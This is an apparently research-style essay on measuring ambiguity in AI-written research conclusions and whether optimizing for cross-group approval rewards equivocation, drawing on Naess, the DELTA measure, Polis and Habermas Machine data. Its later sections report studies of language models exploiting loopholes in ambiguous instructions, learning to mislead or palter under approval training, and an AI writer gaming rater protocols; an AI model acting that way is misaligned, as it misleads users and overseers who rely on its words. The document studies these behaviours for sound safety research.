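Murphy (2014) recounts in *Experimental Philosophy* that in the 1930s Naess attended the seminars of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who kept revising their statements until everyone understood them the same way. Naess was struck by how differently the participants interpreted one another. He also noticed that they relied on intuition about what ordinary people meant by a word, so he started asking ordinary people. He found 37 different theories of truth among them and concluded that there was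 no single common-sense view. A developer who assumes that everyone in School B reads "limits" the same way might be making the same mistake as those philosophers.

Naess and his colleagues in Oslo asked readers questions such as "When you read this sentence, did you take it to mean the following?" They also tallied how particular groups used a word. Naess examined all 192 uses of "démocratie" in a book on Soviet democracy. His colleague Herman Tennessen collected uses of "private enterprise" from two years of Norwegian newspapers and distinguished six conceptions of it. He and Ingemund Gullvåg sorted 7,667 uses by conception, political party and profession. The equivalent for a developer would be to record which school takes which reading.

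Different readings can also make people seem to disagree. In a project published in 2018, 29 teams analysed the same data to find out whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, and their answers varied widely. Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reanalysed the project in 2021 and concluded that the answers varied mainly because the teams had interpreted the question differently. When Auspurg and Brüderl settled on one precise question, the results varied much less.

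### A paraphrase protocol

A developer could adapt Naess's questionnaires to a research conclusion as follows:

1. Someone outside both schools picks the sentence that states the paper's main conclusion.
2. Each rater reads the paper alone and restates that sentence without its key terms. For the equivocal sentence in the running example, the word "limits" would be off the table.
3. The rater describes one result that would show the restated claim to be false.
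4. The rater then votes on the paper and can no longer change the restatement.
5. An editor replaces any vocabulary that would give away the rater's school, and the rater confirms that the meaning has survived.
6. Judges from both schools compare the restatements in pairs, without knowing who wrote them, and ask whether one could be true while the other is false. If not, the two match.
7. Some pairs come up twice, to show how consistent the judges are.

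The panel needs judges from both schools because the schools may disagree about what counts as a match. School A may treat "the model is less disposed to deceive" and "the model deceives less in every situation tested" as almost the same claim, while School B's main complaint is that they are different. A developer should therefore count two restatements as matching only if judges from both schools judge them to match. Naess (2005), in *Synonymity questionnaires in use*, treats sameness of meaning as a hypothesis that fairly simple procedures can test in principle, but warns that such questionnaires do not suit every case and need careful discussion.

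Suppose ten raters from each school restate the ambiguous sentence. In School A, nine read it as removal and one as concealment, and in School B the numbers are reversed. Within each school, 36 of the 45 pairs of raters match, or 80%. Of the 100 pairs with one rater from each school, only 18 match. The developer needs the within-school rate for comparison because people restate even clear sentences clumsily. If the sentence were clear, or if it confused everyone equally, the two rates would be about the same.

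The restatements also allow a stricter bridging score, which counts approval separately for each reading. Suppose the eight raters who approve in each school all found their own view in the sentence. The removal reading is then approved by 80% of School A and by nobody in School B, and the reverse is true of the concealment reading. Each reading scores 0, the lower of the two schools' approval rates, although the sentence as a whole scores 0.8. If all twenty raters restate the open version in the same way and six in each school approve, it still scores 0.6, which is higher than either reading.

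The protocol takes a lot of work because twenty restatements make 190 pairs to compare, although judges could sort the restatements into piles instead. A developer would probably use it to audit a sample of papers rather than to score every draft in a training run.

### How raters could game it

A lazy or partisan rater could restate the sentence as ambiguously as the original, for example as "Training works up to a point," which would match almost anything. Requiring raters to describe a result that would prove the claim false makes this harder, and judges could also be allowed to mark a restatement as too unclear to compare.

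A rater who retreats to a safe claim, as in Shackel's motte and bailey, is harder to catch. A member of School A who wants the paper to pass could write "deceptive answers fell on this test", which members of School B might write too, and then vote based on the much stronger claim he took from the paper. A hostile rater could invent a strained reading so that the restatements don't match, though asking raters to quote the words that support their restatements would expose some of these readings. Most importantly, the developer shouldn't reward raters for matching one another, since they can do that most easily by writing something bland. The developer would do better to check whether each rater's restatement agrees with that rater's own answers about specific outcomes.

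The AI writer can also game the protocol. If match rates feed into its training, it may learn to supply a ready-made paraphrase, such as "In other words, the effect is real but bounded." Raters from both schools would then reword this slightly, and the judges would find a match.

Restating a claim can also change what a reader thinks it means. Murphy explains that Naess and his colleagues paid attention to the point at which people can no longer choose between more precise versions of what they mean. Someone who says "noonish" may have no answer to whether that includes 12:15. A rater who skims fifty drafts may likewise have no definite idea of what "limits" refers to until they have to restate the claim. Restating it makes for better votes, but the protocol then doesn't measure how raters vote without that step. To estimate the difference, a developer could have half the raters in each school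 restate the claim before voting and the other half vote straight away. If approval is lower in the group that restated it, doing so probably made some raters notice a problem.

### Asking which outcomes the claim allows

People can agree on a paraphrase and still apply it differently, so *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* uses cases instead of paraphrases. Its measure, DELTA, is meant for rules and policies. For each case, each rater answers whether the policy permits it and whether the policy prohibits it. The rater's judgment, x, is 1 for "permits" alone, 0 for "prohibits" alone, and 0.5 for both or neither. "Neither" is often a sensible answer. For example, a rule against using AI for homework does not clearly permit or prohibit using AI to quiz oneself on the course.

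If x̄ is the average judgment of all the raters, the disagreement on that case is

4x̄(1 − x̄)

Two verdicts drawn at random from the pool conflict with probability 2x̄(1 − x̄). This is at most one half, so the formula doubles it to give a score from 0 to 1. A policy's DELTA score is the average of these scores over all the cases.

For a research conclusion, raters answer whether it allows a certain result and whether it rules that result out. Suppose someone repeats the training in the running example with ten times the data, and deceptive answers stay at 10%. All ten raters in School A, who read the sentence about "where its limits lie" as describing removal, say this result doesn't fit it, because more training should have helped. All ten in School B, who read the sentence as describing concealment, say the result fits. So x̄ is 0.5 and the score is 1. If 18 of the 20 raters had given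 the same answer, x̄ would have been 0.9 or 0.1 and the score 0.36.

A score of 1 can also come about in another way. If all twenty raters are unsure whether the sentence allows the result, each has an x of 0.5 and the score is again 1. DELTA distinguishes these situations by splitting the score:

4x̄(1 − x̄) = 4 × average of x(1 − x) + 4 × variance of x

The average of x(1 − x) reflects raters' own doubt, and the variance reflects differences between raters. The two schools' firm and opposite answers give 0 + 1, and twenty undecided raters give 1 + 0. Roughly, undecided raters suggest that the sentence is vague, while firm and opposite answers suggest that it is ambiguous.

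Even a large difference between raters need not be a difference between schools. If five raters in each school say yes and five say no, the score is 1 with no individual doubt at all, but the schools do not differ. A developer could separate out the part due to the schools. When they have equal numbers of raters, it is

(average x in School A − average x in School B)²

The variance between schools is 1 in the running example and 0 when both schools split evenly. If 18 of 20 raters agree and both dissenters are in School B, it is only 0.04, out of a total variance of 0.36.

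The average score depends heavily on the choice of cases. Both schools would agree that the sentence is consistent with a result of 11% on a repeat of the original test, so that case scores 0. Three such cases and one contested case would bring the average down to 0.25. DELTA scores are therefore comparable only between texts that the same kind of raters have judged on the same cases. To find hard cases, DELTA's developers gave a language model two policies and asked for situations that would comply with one and violate the other. The same method would work with two restatements from the paraphrase protocol, such as removal and concealment, which is a good reason to collect restatements before writing the cases.

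A text can score low without saying anything useful. "The effects of training deserve further study" allows any result, so it could score 0. A developer who rewarded only low divergence would get more sentences like it. The open version also allows most results of later experiments, so the score can't distinguish it from bland text, and someone still has to read both.

### Tests of the measure

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* tests DELTA on people with 20 university policies on speech. Some are close to the American legal test for incitement, while another says only that the university "affirms its commitment to truth". The 20 cases come from real campus controversies, such as a professor's office-door flag and a student group's application for recognition. Thirty American adults judged each policy, including ten Republicans, ten Democrats and ten independents.

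The paper then compares their scores with those of simulated raters. A language model invented people with opposing interests, such as an administrator and a student activist, and briefly described what each cared about. A cheaper model then answered as each of them. The rank correlation between the human and simulated scores was 0.48, where 1 would mean both ranked the policies in the same order. That correlation is moderate, and it is imprecise because it comes from only 20 policies on one subject. Still, the simulated raters matched the human scores much better than a model that rated ambiguity directly or one told to imagine how people with different views might disagree. Counting abstract and concrete words helped little.

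For alignment research, this supports the method more than the simulation. If the simulated raters only moderately reproduce disagreements about campus speech, a widely discussed topic, they may do worse on disputes between small schools of researchers. Human raters would need a lot of time, but not a prohibitive amount. Participants in the campus study judged 20 cases against two policies in a median time of 18 minutes. At that speed, twenty experts could judge one conclusion on 20 cases in about three hours of combined work, though technical cases would surely take longer. Smaller panels might be enough, since about 8 simulated raters and 15 cases produced nearly the same ranking as the full 30 raters and 20 cases. But the smaller sets were sampled from the same pool, so the result doesn't show that different raters or cases would give the same ranking.

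Another test used twenty deliberately misleading policies in a setting modelled on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Ten sounded vague but led two groups of simulated raters to the same verdicts, while the other ten sounded precise but contained a term that the groups understood differently. DELTA ranked the ten vague-sounding policies as the least ambiguous. Direct AI ratings ranked the twenty policies almost backwards.

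A model that looks only for vague language could flag the wrong sentence. For example, both schools would agree that "Developers must not be careless about testing" prohibits releasing a model without any tests, even though it sounds vague. "Developers may release a model once held-out tests have demonstrated that it does not deceive" sounds more precise, but School A thinks such tests can demonstrate this and School B doubts it.

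The test is stronger evidence against direct ratings than for DELTA. Its designers chose the policies to expose the weakness of direct ratings and wrote the simulated raters to hold the two opposing interpretations. They don't claim that DELTA would withstand texts written to defeat it. An AI writer in training might produce such texts by accident, for instance by learning to be clear only about the cases the developer usually asks about. Keeping the cases secret and changing them regularly would help.

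None of these tests used scientific conclusions, and all of them compared DELTA with judgments that people or models gave on request. Evidence that high scores predict real disputes would be more convincing. The paper cites one result of that kind for a different method. Hall and Paschal (2026) had a language model grade prediction-market contracts for clarity, and the grades predicted fairly well which contracts traders would later dispute.

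### Panels of AI interpreters

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measure ambiguity in a similar way. They study the written rules that developers use to train AI systems and compare them with laws. They point out that ambiguous drafting can help a law pass, because each legislator can settle on the meaning they prefer. A bridging score might reward this kind of strategic ambiguity.

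Their measure is the Shannon entropy of the judgments that a set of reasonable interpreters reach about one scenario. If a share p say that an action complies with a rule and the rest say that it does not, the entropy in bits is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For yes-or-no answers, this ranks splits in the same order as DELTA does:

| Split among 20 interpreters | DELTA | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
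| 20 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 to 2 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| 16 to 4 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 12 to 8 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 10 to 10 | 1 | 1 |

He et al. had five open-weight language models judge whether real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from the principles behind Anthropic's Claude models. For 20 of the rules, the models' verdicts differed in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including one about showing "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they differed in more than 85%.

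A single dissenter prevents unanimity, so the figure for the 20 rules is less striking than it seems. If each model made a mistake at random 13% of the time, the panel would split in about half of the scenarios even under a perfectly clear rule. Random mistakes are a much less plausible explanation for the two worst rules, because each model would have to make one almost a third of the time.

He and colleagues then told all five models to follow the same principle of interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly. This usually reduced disagreement on the five rules they tested. A developer could similarly tell raters to assume that a conclusion claims no more than the data directly show. But later readers wouldn't have that instruction, so it might lower the measured divergence without making the sentence any clearer to them, and rewriting the sentence would be safer.

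*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) reports how often two ways of applying the same principles led to the same choice. Language models wrote short lists of principles to explain people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. In one method, a model read the whole list and picked an answer. In the other, a model applied each principle separately and the majority decided. The two methods picked the same answer only 73% of the time, when coin tosses would have agreed 50% of the time. Revising the principles using examples where they had failed raised agreement to 78%.

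This 73% compares two methods rather than human readers, and part of the difference comes from how the methods weigh conflicting principles. A separate comparison in the same paper comes closer to measuring differences in interpretation. When two models applied the same principle and both rated it relevant, they favored the same answer 73% of the time, compared with 81% agreement within a single model. Inconsistency within a single model could therefore account for most of the disagreement between models.

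A developer who measures divergence between schools needs a similar baseline. If raters who see the same case again after two weeks give the same answer only 80% of the time, 73% agreement between the schools is not a concern, but 30% would be.

### When a reader is simply wrong

Readers can disagree about a clear sentence because some have misread it. Suppose the paper states on its fourth page that the model also stayed honest when it had no way to recognise a test, and School B's raters overlook this. That oversight would make their reading of the conclusion differ from School A's, even though the paper was clear. Critics made a similar complaint about Naess's questionnaires. As Murphy recounts, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin expected other philosophers to reply that arithmetic would be safe even if 25.8% of people thought two and two made five.

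Lawyers regularly face this problem. In *Ambiguity in Law*, Garner argues that persistent disagreement among careful readers is evidence of ambiguity, though disagreement alone does not establish it, since judges and lawyers can be mistaken. If a trial court, an appeal court and a supreme court each call a text unambiguous but give it different meanings, the text probably supports more than one serious reading. The legal test is whether a text has more than one reasonable interpretation, and Garner points out that "reasonable" is itself vague.

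A developer can check whether a disagreement persists by showing each rater, after the vote, the rival restatement and the words its author quoted in support, then asking whether a careful reader could understand the paper that way. If School B's raters look at page four and withdraw their reading, that reading was a mistake. If both schools still find support for their own readings in the text, the sentence is probably ambiguous. The DELTA paper cites a 2019 study in which Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked people whether one sentence followed from another. In many examples, people still disagreed after the researchers collected more judgments and provided more context.

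Approval based on a misreading is not evidence for the paper's claim, so the developer should discount those votes even if the paper is clearly written. But the developer should not penalize the AI writer for them, because that would teach it to write for careless readers. Penalties should depend on the disagreement that remains after raters have seen each other's readings. A school could still insist on a far-fetched reading to get a paper it dislikes penalized, so someone has to judge which readings are reasonable. Measuring divergence also can't detect a mistake that all twenty raters make, because their divergence would be zero.

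Finding the cause of an ambiguity also helps an author remove it. Garner distinguishes words with two established meanings from words whose meaning is clear but which could refer to two different things. An example of the second kind is a contract that named a ship called Peerless when there were two ships of that name. "Where its limits lie" is more like this second kind. Both schools know what a limit is, but one thinks of how far this round of training got and the other of how deep any such training can go. Defining "limit" would not help much, and the author would have to say which limit the paper found.

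Raters can also understand a claim the same way and still give different answers about cases. "Training removed most of the disposition to deceive" is fairly clear, but raters may disagree about whether it allows the figure to stay at 10% after training on ten times the data. One may expect more data to keep helping, while another expects the gains to run out. If their restatements match but their answers about cases differ, they probably disagree about how AI models learn rather than about what the author meant, and a further experiment would help more than rewording the claim.

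## Whether ambiguous statements win cross-group support in practice

In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues compared ambiguity with votes in four conversations on Polis, a deliberation platform. They found no tendency for more ambiguous statements to do better in any of the four, and in one such statements may have done slightly worse. They had expected ambiguous statements to do better, as they should if ambiguity wins approval from opposed groups. No other study seems to have measured interpretive divergence and cross-group approval on the same texts, so any conclusion depends heavily on how reliable this one is.

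### Votes on Polis

Participants in a Polis conversation submit short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's. According to Blair and colleagues, the software then finds groups of people who vote alike by filling in the missing votes, reducing each person's votes to a point on a plane and clustering the points. It found two main groups in each of these conversations.

The first conversation, in 2015, asked whether the ride-hailing service UberX should have to follow the same laws as Taiwan's taxis. In the other three, from 2022, an Austrian citizens' assembly on climate policy asked the public about consumption, housing and energy. Dong and colleagues scored the statements with DELTA, in this case by asking 30 simulated raters which concrete policies each statement supported or opposed. They compared each statement's score with the lower of the two groups' approval rates,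 using only statements that at least 20% of each group had responded to.

| Conversation | Statements submitted | Scored for ambiguity | Compared with votes | Size of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing, Taiwan | 199 | 72 | 63 | 410 and 398 |
| Consumption, Austria | 522 | 275 | 126 | 540 and 134 |
| Housing, Austria | 613 | 314 | 91 | 335 and 705 |
| Energy, Austria | 1,041 | 515 | 133 | 206 and 984 |

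At the 20% cutoff, the Pearson correlation between ambiguity and approval was not significant in any conversation. Since that cutoff is arbitrary, Dong and colleagues also calculated rank correlations at every cutoff from 0 to 90%. For ride-hailing and consumption, these stayed between −0.30 and 0.16 and were never distinguishable from zero. Housing showed a weak negative correlation of about −0.15 with no cutoff, when some approval rates rested on very few votes. It also showed a positive correlation at a single high cutoff, which is no more than chance would produce among about 120 estimates.

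Energy is the exception, with a rank correlation that was negative at every cutoff and significant between the 10% and 40% cutoffs (−0.14 to −0.30). Dong and colleagues call this only suggestive, because it appears in one of four conversations and is weaker in the Pearson correlation.

Their approval rates leave out people who passed. If 40 members of a group agree with a statement, 10 disagree and 50 pass, its approval rate is about 0.79. That figure includes one imaginary vote on each side, which they add to steady estimates from small samples. People may well pass on statements they can't make sense of, in which case counting passes as a lack of approval would lower the scores of ambiguous statements more. Leaving passes out therefore probably favored ambiguous statements, but they still gained no advantage.

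The test could nevertheless have missed a modest effect. With 63 statements, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about 0.25 either way, and with 133 it is about 0.17. The ambiguity scores are also noisy. If simulated raters match people no better on Polis statements than on campus speech policies, where the correlation was 0.48, a true correlation of 0.3 between ambiguity and approval would show up as roughly

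0.3 × 0.48 ≈ 0.14

which is within the margin of error for each of the four conversations. A strong general advantage for ambiguous statements is hard to square with these results, but a small one is not.

### Ratings of AI-written group statements

Dong and colleagues also analysed statements that an AI system had written to win agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built this system, named it the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group, usually five people, writes a paragraph giving their opinion on a question. One language model drafts candidate group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the top candidates. The members rate and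 rank these and critique the winner, and the system then drafts revised versions.

The statements came from an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public. They addressed eight questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, and Dong and colleagues scored the ambiguity of the 612 that participants' groups had ranked highest. They then analyzed 1,706 ratings of agreement from the 203 rounds of deliberation that began with at least one member on each side. As ambiguity rose, the share of "strongly agree" ratings fell significantly. The combined share of slight agreement and neutral ratings grew by about as much, and the share of people who disagreed changed little.

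Dong and colleagues conclude that ambiguity fails to win over opponents and makes supporters less enthusiastic. Their evidence is stronger for the first claim than for the second. They used members' initial positions to identify divided groups, but the published curves combine supporters' and opponents' ratings, so the drop in enthusiasm could have come from either side. The existing data could be used to plot separate curves, which would show which side it came from.

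All 612 statements had also already won a vote within their group, so comparing them can't show whether ambiguous drafts usually won or lost that vote. The published data include the losing drafts, about 2,700 statements in all, and every member's ranking of them. Someone could use these rankings to check whether the more ambiguous drafts tended to win when the same people judged several drafts on the same question. That test would be closer to the situation where a developer generates several conclusions and keeps the highest-scoring one.

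Such a developer would miss the shift from strong to slight agreement if it collected only yes-or-no votes. If ten raters in a hundred moved from "strongly agree" to "slightly agree", the approval rate would stay the same, but the average on a seven-point scale would drop by 0.2. If alignment researchers react to ambiguity as these Britons did, asking them how strongly they agree would put ambiguous drafts at a small disadvantage.

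### Why the models and experiments might still be right

The conflict with the earlier evidence is smaller than it first appears. In the experiments on voters, a vague candidate gained support mainly from people who already had a reason to trust him. Polis participants vote on short statements by strangers, so those experiments suggest that vagueness would gain little or no support there. In the rough model of two schools, ambiguity also gains support only if most raters take the friendly reading and few notice the other. Either condition may have failed on Polis.

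Dong and colleagues suggest that people distrust an unclear proposal because it doesn't tell them what would happen in practice. The decline in strong agreement fits this explanation, but it fits blandness equally well, since few people strongly agree with a statement that says little. The critiques from the British assembly could help distinguish the two explanations. If members complained that an ambiguous statement might commit them to something they opposed, they had noticed more than one reading. If they complained that it said nothing, the statement was probably vague. If they each criticised it as though it had one obvious meaning, but not the same one, that would be evidence of unnoticed differences in interpretation, which a bridging score conceals.

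Distrust of this kind may matter less for research findings. Someone who votes for an ambiguous climate policy may have to live with whichever version the government adopts, whereas a rater who approves an ambiguous conclusion about deception already has the confirmation he wanted. The test can't measure this difference, because Dong and colleagues deliberately left out most of the statements that resemble findings. They removed 22 comparisons of Uber and taxis from the Taiwanese data, such as a claim that UberX offers better quality on average, and dropped a question from the British data about whether the Internet has been good for humanity. This was reasonable, since DELTA as they used it needs a proposal that raters can apply to cases. But a claim about what training did to a model resembles the comparisons they removed much more than the proposals they kept.

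The simulated raters raise a more specific problem than noise, because the language model that invented them did not base them on the two groups that voted. One of the people it invented to interpret British statements about prisons was a 67-year-old homeowner in Michigan who wanted the savings from smaller prisons to appear on her property tax bill. Raters like her could interpret a statement differently from the other raters even if both voting groups understood it the same way. The raters could also agree on the meaning of a statement that the two voting groups understood differently, and such statements matter most here. The raters also judged machine translations of the Chinese and German statements, whereas the participants had voted on the originals.

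A bland statement and an equivocal one can also have the same DELTA score, and if voters disliked the first kind and liked the second, the two effects could cancel out. Separating each rater's own doubt from disagreement between raters would be an easy way to check. Improving the simulated raters might not solve the problem. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying the contested parts of a scoring guide made AI judges agree more with one another about a set of texts, but produced no detectable change in their agreement with human experts. Asking members of the two voting groups to interpret a few dozen statements would be more informative.

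The most serious reason for caution is that a correlation describes typical statements, whereas an optimizer looks for exceptional ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every clear draft scores 0.5. Nine in ten ambiguous drafts score 0.4 because readers find them evasive, and the tenth scores 0.8 because each side sees its own view in it. Ambiguous drafts then average 0.44, so ambiguity and approval are negatively correlated. Yet a developer who generates 32 drafts, half of them ambiguous, and keeps the best will end up with an ambiguous one with probability

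1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81

The Polis data could show whether ambiguous statements are unusually common among those with the highest cross-group approval. But there are only 413 statements, so the top 5% would be about 20, and people who were not trying to maximize a score may never have written the kind of sentence an optimizer would find.

### Text written to win approval

The Habermas Machine provides some evidence about optimizing for approval, because its developers trained it to win approval and it chose among many drafts by predicted approval. Participants preferred its statements 56% of the time over those written by people whom Tessler and colleagues had trained and paid for the task. A panel of 155 outside raters also judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human ones. So optimizing for approval does not always make text read as evasive. But the panel did not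 compare what different people took the statements to mean.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that the result might not extend to much larger groups, where optimizing for endorsement could produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". Readers would spot such statements more easily than equivocal ones.

In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) asked 44 students to write policies on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers, and to revise them to win as much support as possible, with a $50 bonus for the most successful. A language model predicted the support from interviews with 90 Americans. One group of students saw only how predicted support changed with each revision, which resembles a bare approval score. The other group could also listen to the interviewees explain their views.

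Both groups raised average predicted support from around 50% to between 70% and 75%. The students who saw only the numbers acknowledged opposing perspectives much less often, averaging 0.31 against the other group's 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. In interviews, students who saw only the numbers described adding words to "mask the meaning" of a statement, and one admitted to "trying to convolute" it. This is the closest thing to a direct observation of writers being obscure because a score rewarded it.

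This is still only anecdotal evidence about ambiguity. Ravi and colleagues interviewed 12 of the students, and their measure of how specific the policies were showed no significant difference between the groups (1.57 against 1.68 out of 3). They did not test whether supporters and opponents understood a policy differently. The students were also trying to maximize the average support predicted by a model, not the lower of two groups' approval rates. The experiment does suggest that feedback with reasons leads to more considerate writing than a number alone, without reducing support. A developer could apply this by giving an AI writer the raters' written objections as well as their votes.

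Community Notes now has an AI writer that its makers optimized for approval across opposed groups. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They trained one of its two language models on what raters had previously found helpful. The system drafts up to three notes with each model, keeps the most promising, filters out those that look unlikely to succeed and deletes published drafts that get poor early ratings. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that won enough cross-group support for X to show them widely. Miller and colleagues evaluate its speed, success rate and use of raters' time, but not whether raters with opposed views understand its notes the same way.

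Their design makes such a study feasible. On a random 10% of posts, the system could submit a second note by the other model, which had no special training on Community Notes data. Researchers could show both notes to people from each political camp, ask what each note implies about the post, and see whether the camps' answers differ more for the specially trained model's notes. The comparison would be imperfect because the two models work from different prompts and both notes have passed the same filters, which may favor ambiguity. The researchers could also borrow a method from *Illusion of Alignment* (2026), in which a language model detects apparent agreement in a conversation and asks a question to test whether the participants mean the same thing.

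A clear difference between the two models would be strong evidence that training on cross-group approval encourages ambiguity. A null result would be harder to generalize to alignment research, because a note usually corrects a specific factual claim and links to a source readers can check. That leaves less room for rival readings than a sentence interpreting a drop in deceptive answers.

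## Tests of language models as writers and detectors of ambiguity

Selecting text by a bridging score can make ambiguous sentences common even if the AI system that writes them never detects the second meaning. A system that does detect it could also write such sentences on purpose. By 2025, some language models could identify two meanings in an instruction and act on whichever one served their assigned goal.

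### Exploiting an ambiguous instruction

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, gave models a goal and then a request that conflicted with it. In one task, a model had a stock of objects, such as gold rings, and instructions to keep as many as possible while complying with the user. The user then asked for "some". Someone who asks for some rings almost certainly wants more than one, but a single ring arguably satisfies the request. Llama-3.1-70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, and it generally did so whether it had ten objects or ten thousand. Gemini 2.0 Flash also used the loophole, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Qwen models tended to give more than one. In a separate multiple-choice question, all of the larger models correctly answered every time that the user wanted more than one, so misunderstanding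 does not explain the difference.

Another task used rules whose meaning depends on how the reader groups the words. In one card game, a card earns 10 points if it is diamond-shaped and has a white background or has a letter H, and 90 points otherwise. The player holds a black heart with an H on it. If the H is enough by itself, the card earns 10, but if only diamonds can qualify, it earns 90. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote out both groupings and chose the 90. Choi and colleagues paired every rule with a copy that swapped the payoffs, so a model that always grouped the words the same way would average halfway between the two payoffs. Larger Qwen models earned higher payoffs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the ambiguity most, though it fell far short of the maximum. A similar test with tax laws is harder to interpret, because many of the models treated lower tax payments as what the government would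 prefer.

These models interpreted someone else's ambiguous words but did not write their own. Their prompts also stated the conflicting goal, whereas an AI research writer would acquire one through training. The results show that a model can identify the meaning a person expects and still act on another that the words allow. A writer would need a similar ability to predict how Schools A and B will each read a sentence. Current models are well ahead of the ones tested and are probably better at identifying what readers expect.

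### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train language models on human approval, using a reward model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that such training made small models more convincing but hardly more correct. People approved of the models' answers to reading questions 6 to 9 percentage points more often, and of their programs 14 points more often. In one set-up, people who had three minutes to check an answer accepted 65% of the wrong answers after the training, up from 41% before it.

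Those figures are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may account for much of the result. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In the version on ICLR Blogposts, they add that they do not question the general point that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Even so, the experiment now adds little to Bowkis and colleagues' argument about optimization pressure. It also used questions with one correct answer, so it could not have shown whether approval training produces sentences with two readings.

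*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the wording of small Llama models' answers before and after training for user satisfaction. In a simulated online shop, one of the test settings, more than 80% of answers got the top rating after training. Weasel words, vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, became 26.8% more frequent. An example is the claim that a product "may" improve results in "some" cases. Paltering, misleading people with literally true statements, rose by 57.8%. A financial adviser palters by praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its high risks. On two other sets of prompts, one of them political, weasel words rose by about 10% and paltering by 8% and 4%.

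Weasel words make a claim vague, and paltering leads all its readers to the same false belief. An equivocal conclusion is not quite either. The sentence about "what behavioural training can do and where its limits lie" is closer to paltering because its author can defend every word, but it leads the two schools to opposite beliefs.

Another result from the shop, more relevant to the running example, concerns cases where the assistant had no information about the feature a customer wanted. Before approval training, Llama-3-8B described the feature as unknown in 62% of these cases, and afterwards in only 10%. The share in which it claimed that the product had the feature rose from 21% to 85%. The drop in open answers gives some support to the assumption that raters mark down an openly undecided conclusion. But the customers all hoped for the same answer. If two schools hoped for opposite answers,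 a confident claim either way would displease one of them, and the experiment doesn't show what the model would learn to write in that case.

Another test came closer to the problem of pleasing two audiences. Liang and colleagues told several commercial models to serve both a user who wanted honest advice and an institution with commercial interests. All four kinds of misleading language in the study became more common, and weasel words rose by 13.9% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only the user would read the answer, so the conflict was again not between two groups of readers.

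An AI judge counted the misleading phrases. Human annotators disagreed a great deal about which answers contained them, with agreement between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge matched the majority's verdict in 70% to 90% of cases, which is probably good enough to show a large shift across thousands of answers, but its label on any single answer is unreliable.

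A reward model can also favor unclear text more than the people it imitates. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares how people, reward models and AI judges choose between two answers, one of which has an added fault such as vagueness. The reward models and AI judges chose the vague answers more often than people did. If a developer trained a reward model on the votes of alignment researchers, an AI writer trained against it might therefore learn to be vaguer than those researchers would like.

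### Training on expert prose

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion of a published computer science paper from the rest of the paper. Ordinary AI judges were a poor guide to quality, since they preferred the AI-written section to the published one in 64% to 85% of comparisons. Li and colleagues therefore had a language model repeatedly revise the instructions for writing grading rubrics until the rubrics scored the published sections higher than the AI-written ones. Training Qwen3.5-27B to do well on those rubrics raised its score from 8.1 to 9.6, with the human originals set at 10. In a small blind comparison on sections of their own papers, Li and colleagues preferred the trained model's version to the untrained model's 16 times out of 18.

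The final score is the lowest of three scores, each from a different round of rubrics. The simplest bridging score uses the same formula, but these rubrics all reward resemblance to the same published prose and do not represent rival schools. Li and colleagues also did not test whether readers with different views interpreted a section the same way.

Their method could make ambiguity rarer or more common. The rubrics reward precise detail, which should make it rarer. But they also reward economy and penalize sections that repeat the whole paper, and a short conclusion may omit the sentence that would rule out one of its readings. If some of the published conclusions are equivocal, rubrics designed to rank them highest might reward equivocation too.

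To show how approval from rival alignment schools affects a research writer, an experiment would need both research text and a bridging reward. Li and colleagues used research text, and the makers of the AI writer for Community Notes used a bridging reward, but no published experiment appears to have combined them.

### Defining ambiguity by what follows from a sentence

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines ambiguity in a way that an automatic detector can test. Its benchmark, AmbiEnt, contains 1,645 pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A pair is ambiguous if different readings of a sentence lead to different answers, as they do in about 35% of the pairs. For example, "John and Anna are married" contradicts "John and Anna are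 not a couple" if it means that they are married to each other. If it means only that each of them is married, it neither implies nor contradicts the second sentence.

The definition works well on the equivocal sentence in the running example. Pairing that sentence with "Most of the disposition to deceive is gone" reveals the ambiguity, because the second sentence follows from the removal reading and contradicts the concealment reading. The ambiguity would not show up if the test sentence were "Deceptive answers fell on this test", since both readings would give the same answer. A detector therefore depends on test sentences that separate the readings, much as DELTA depends on contested cases.

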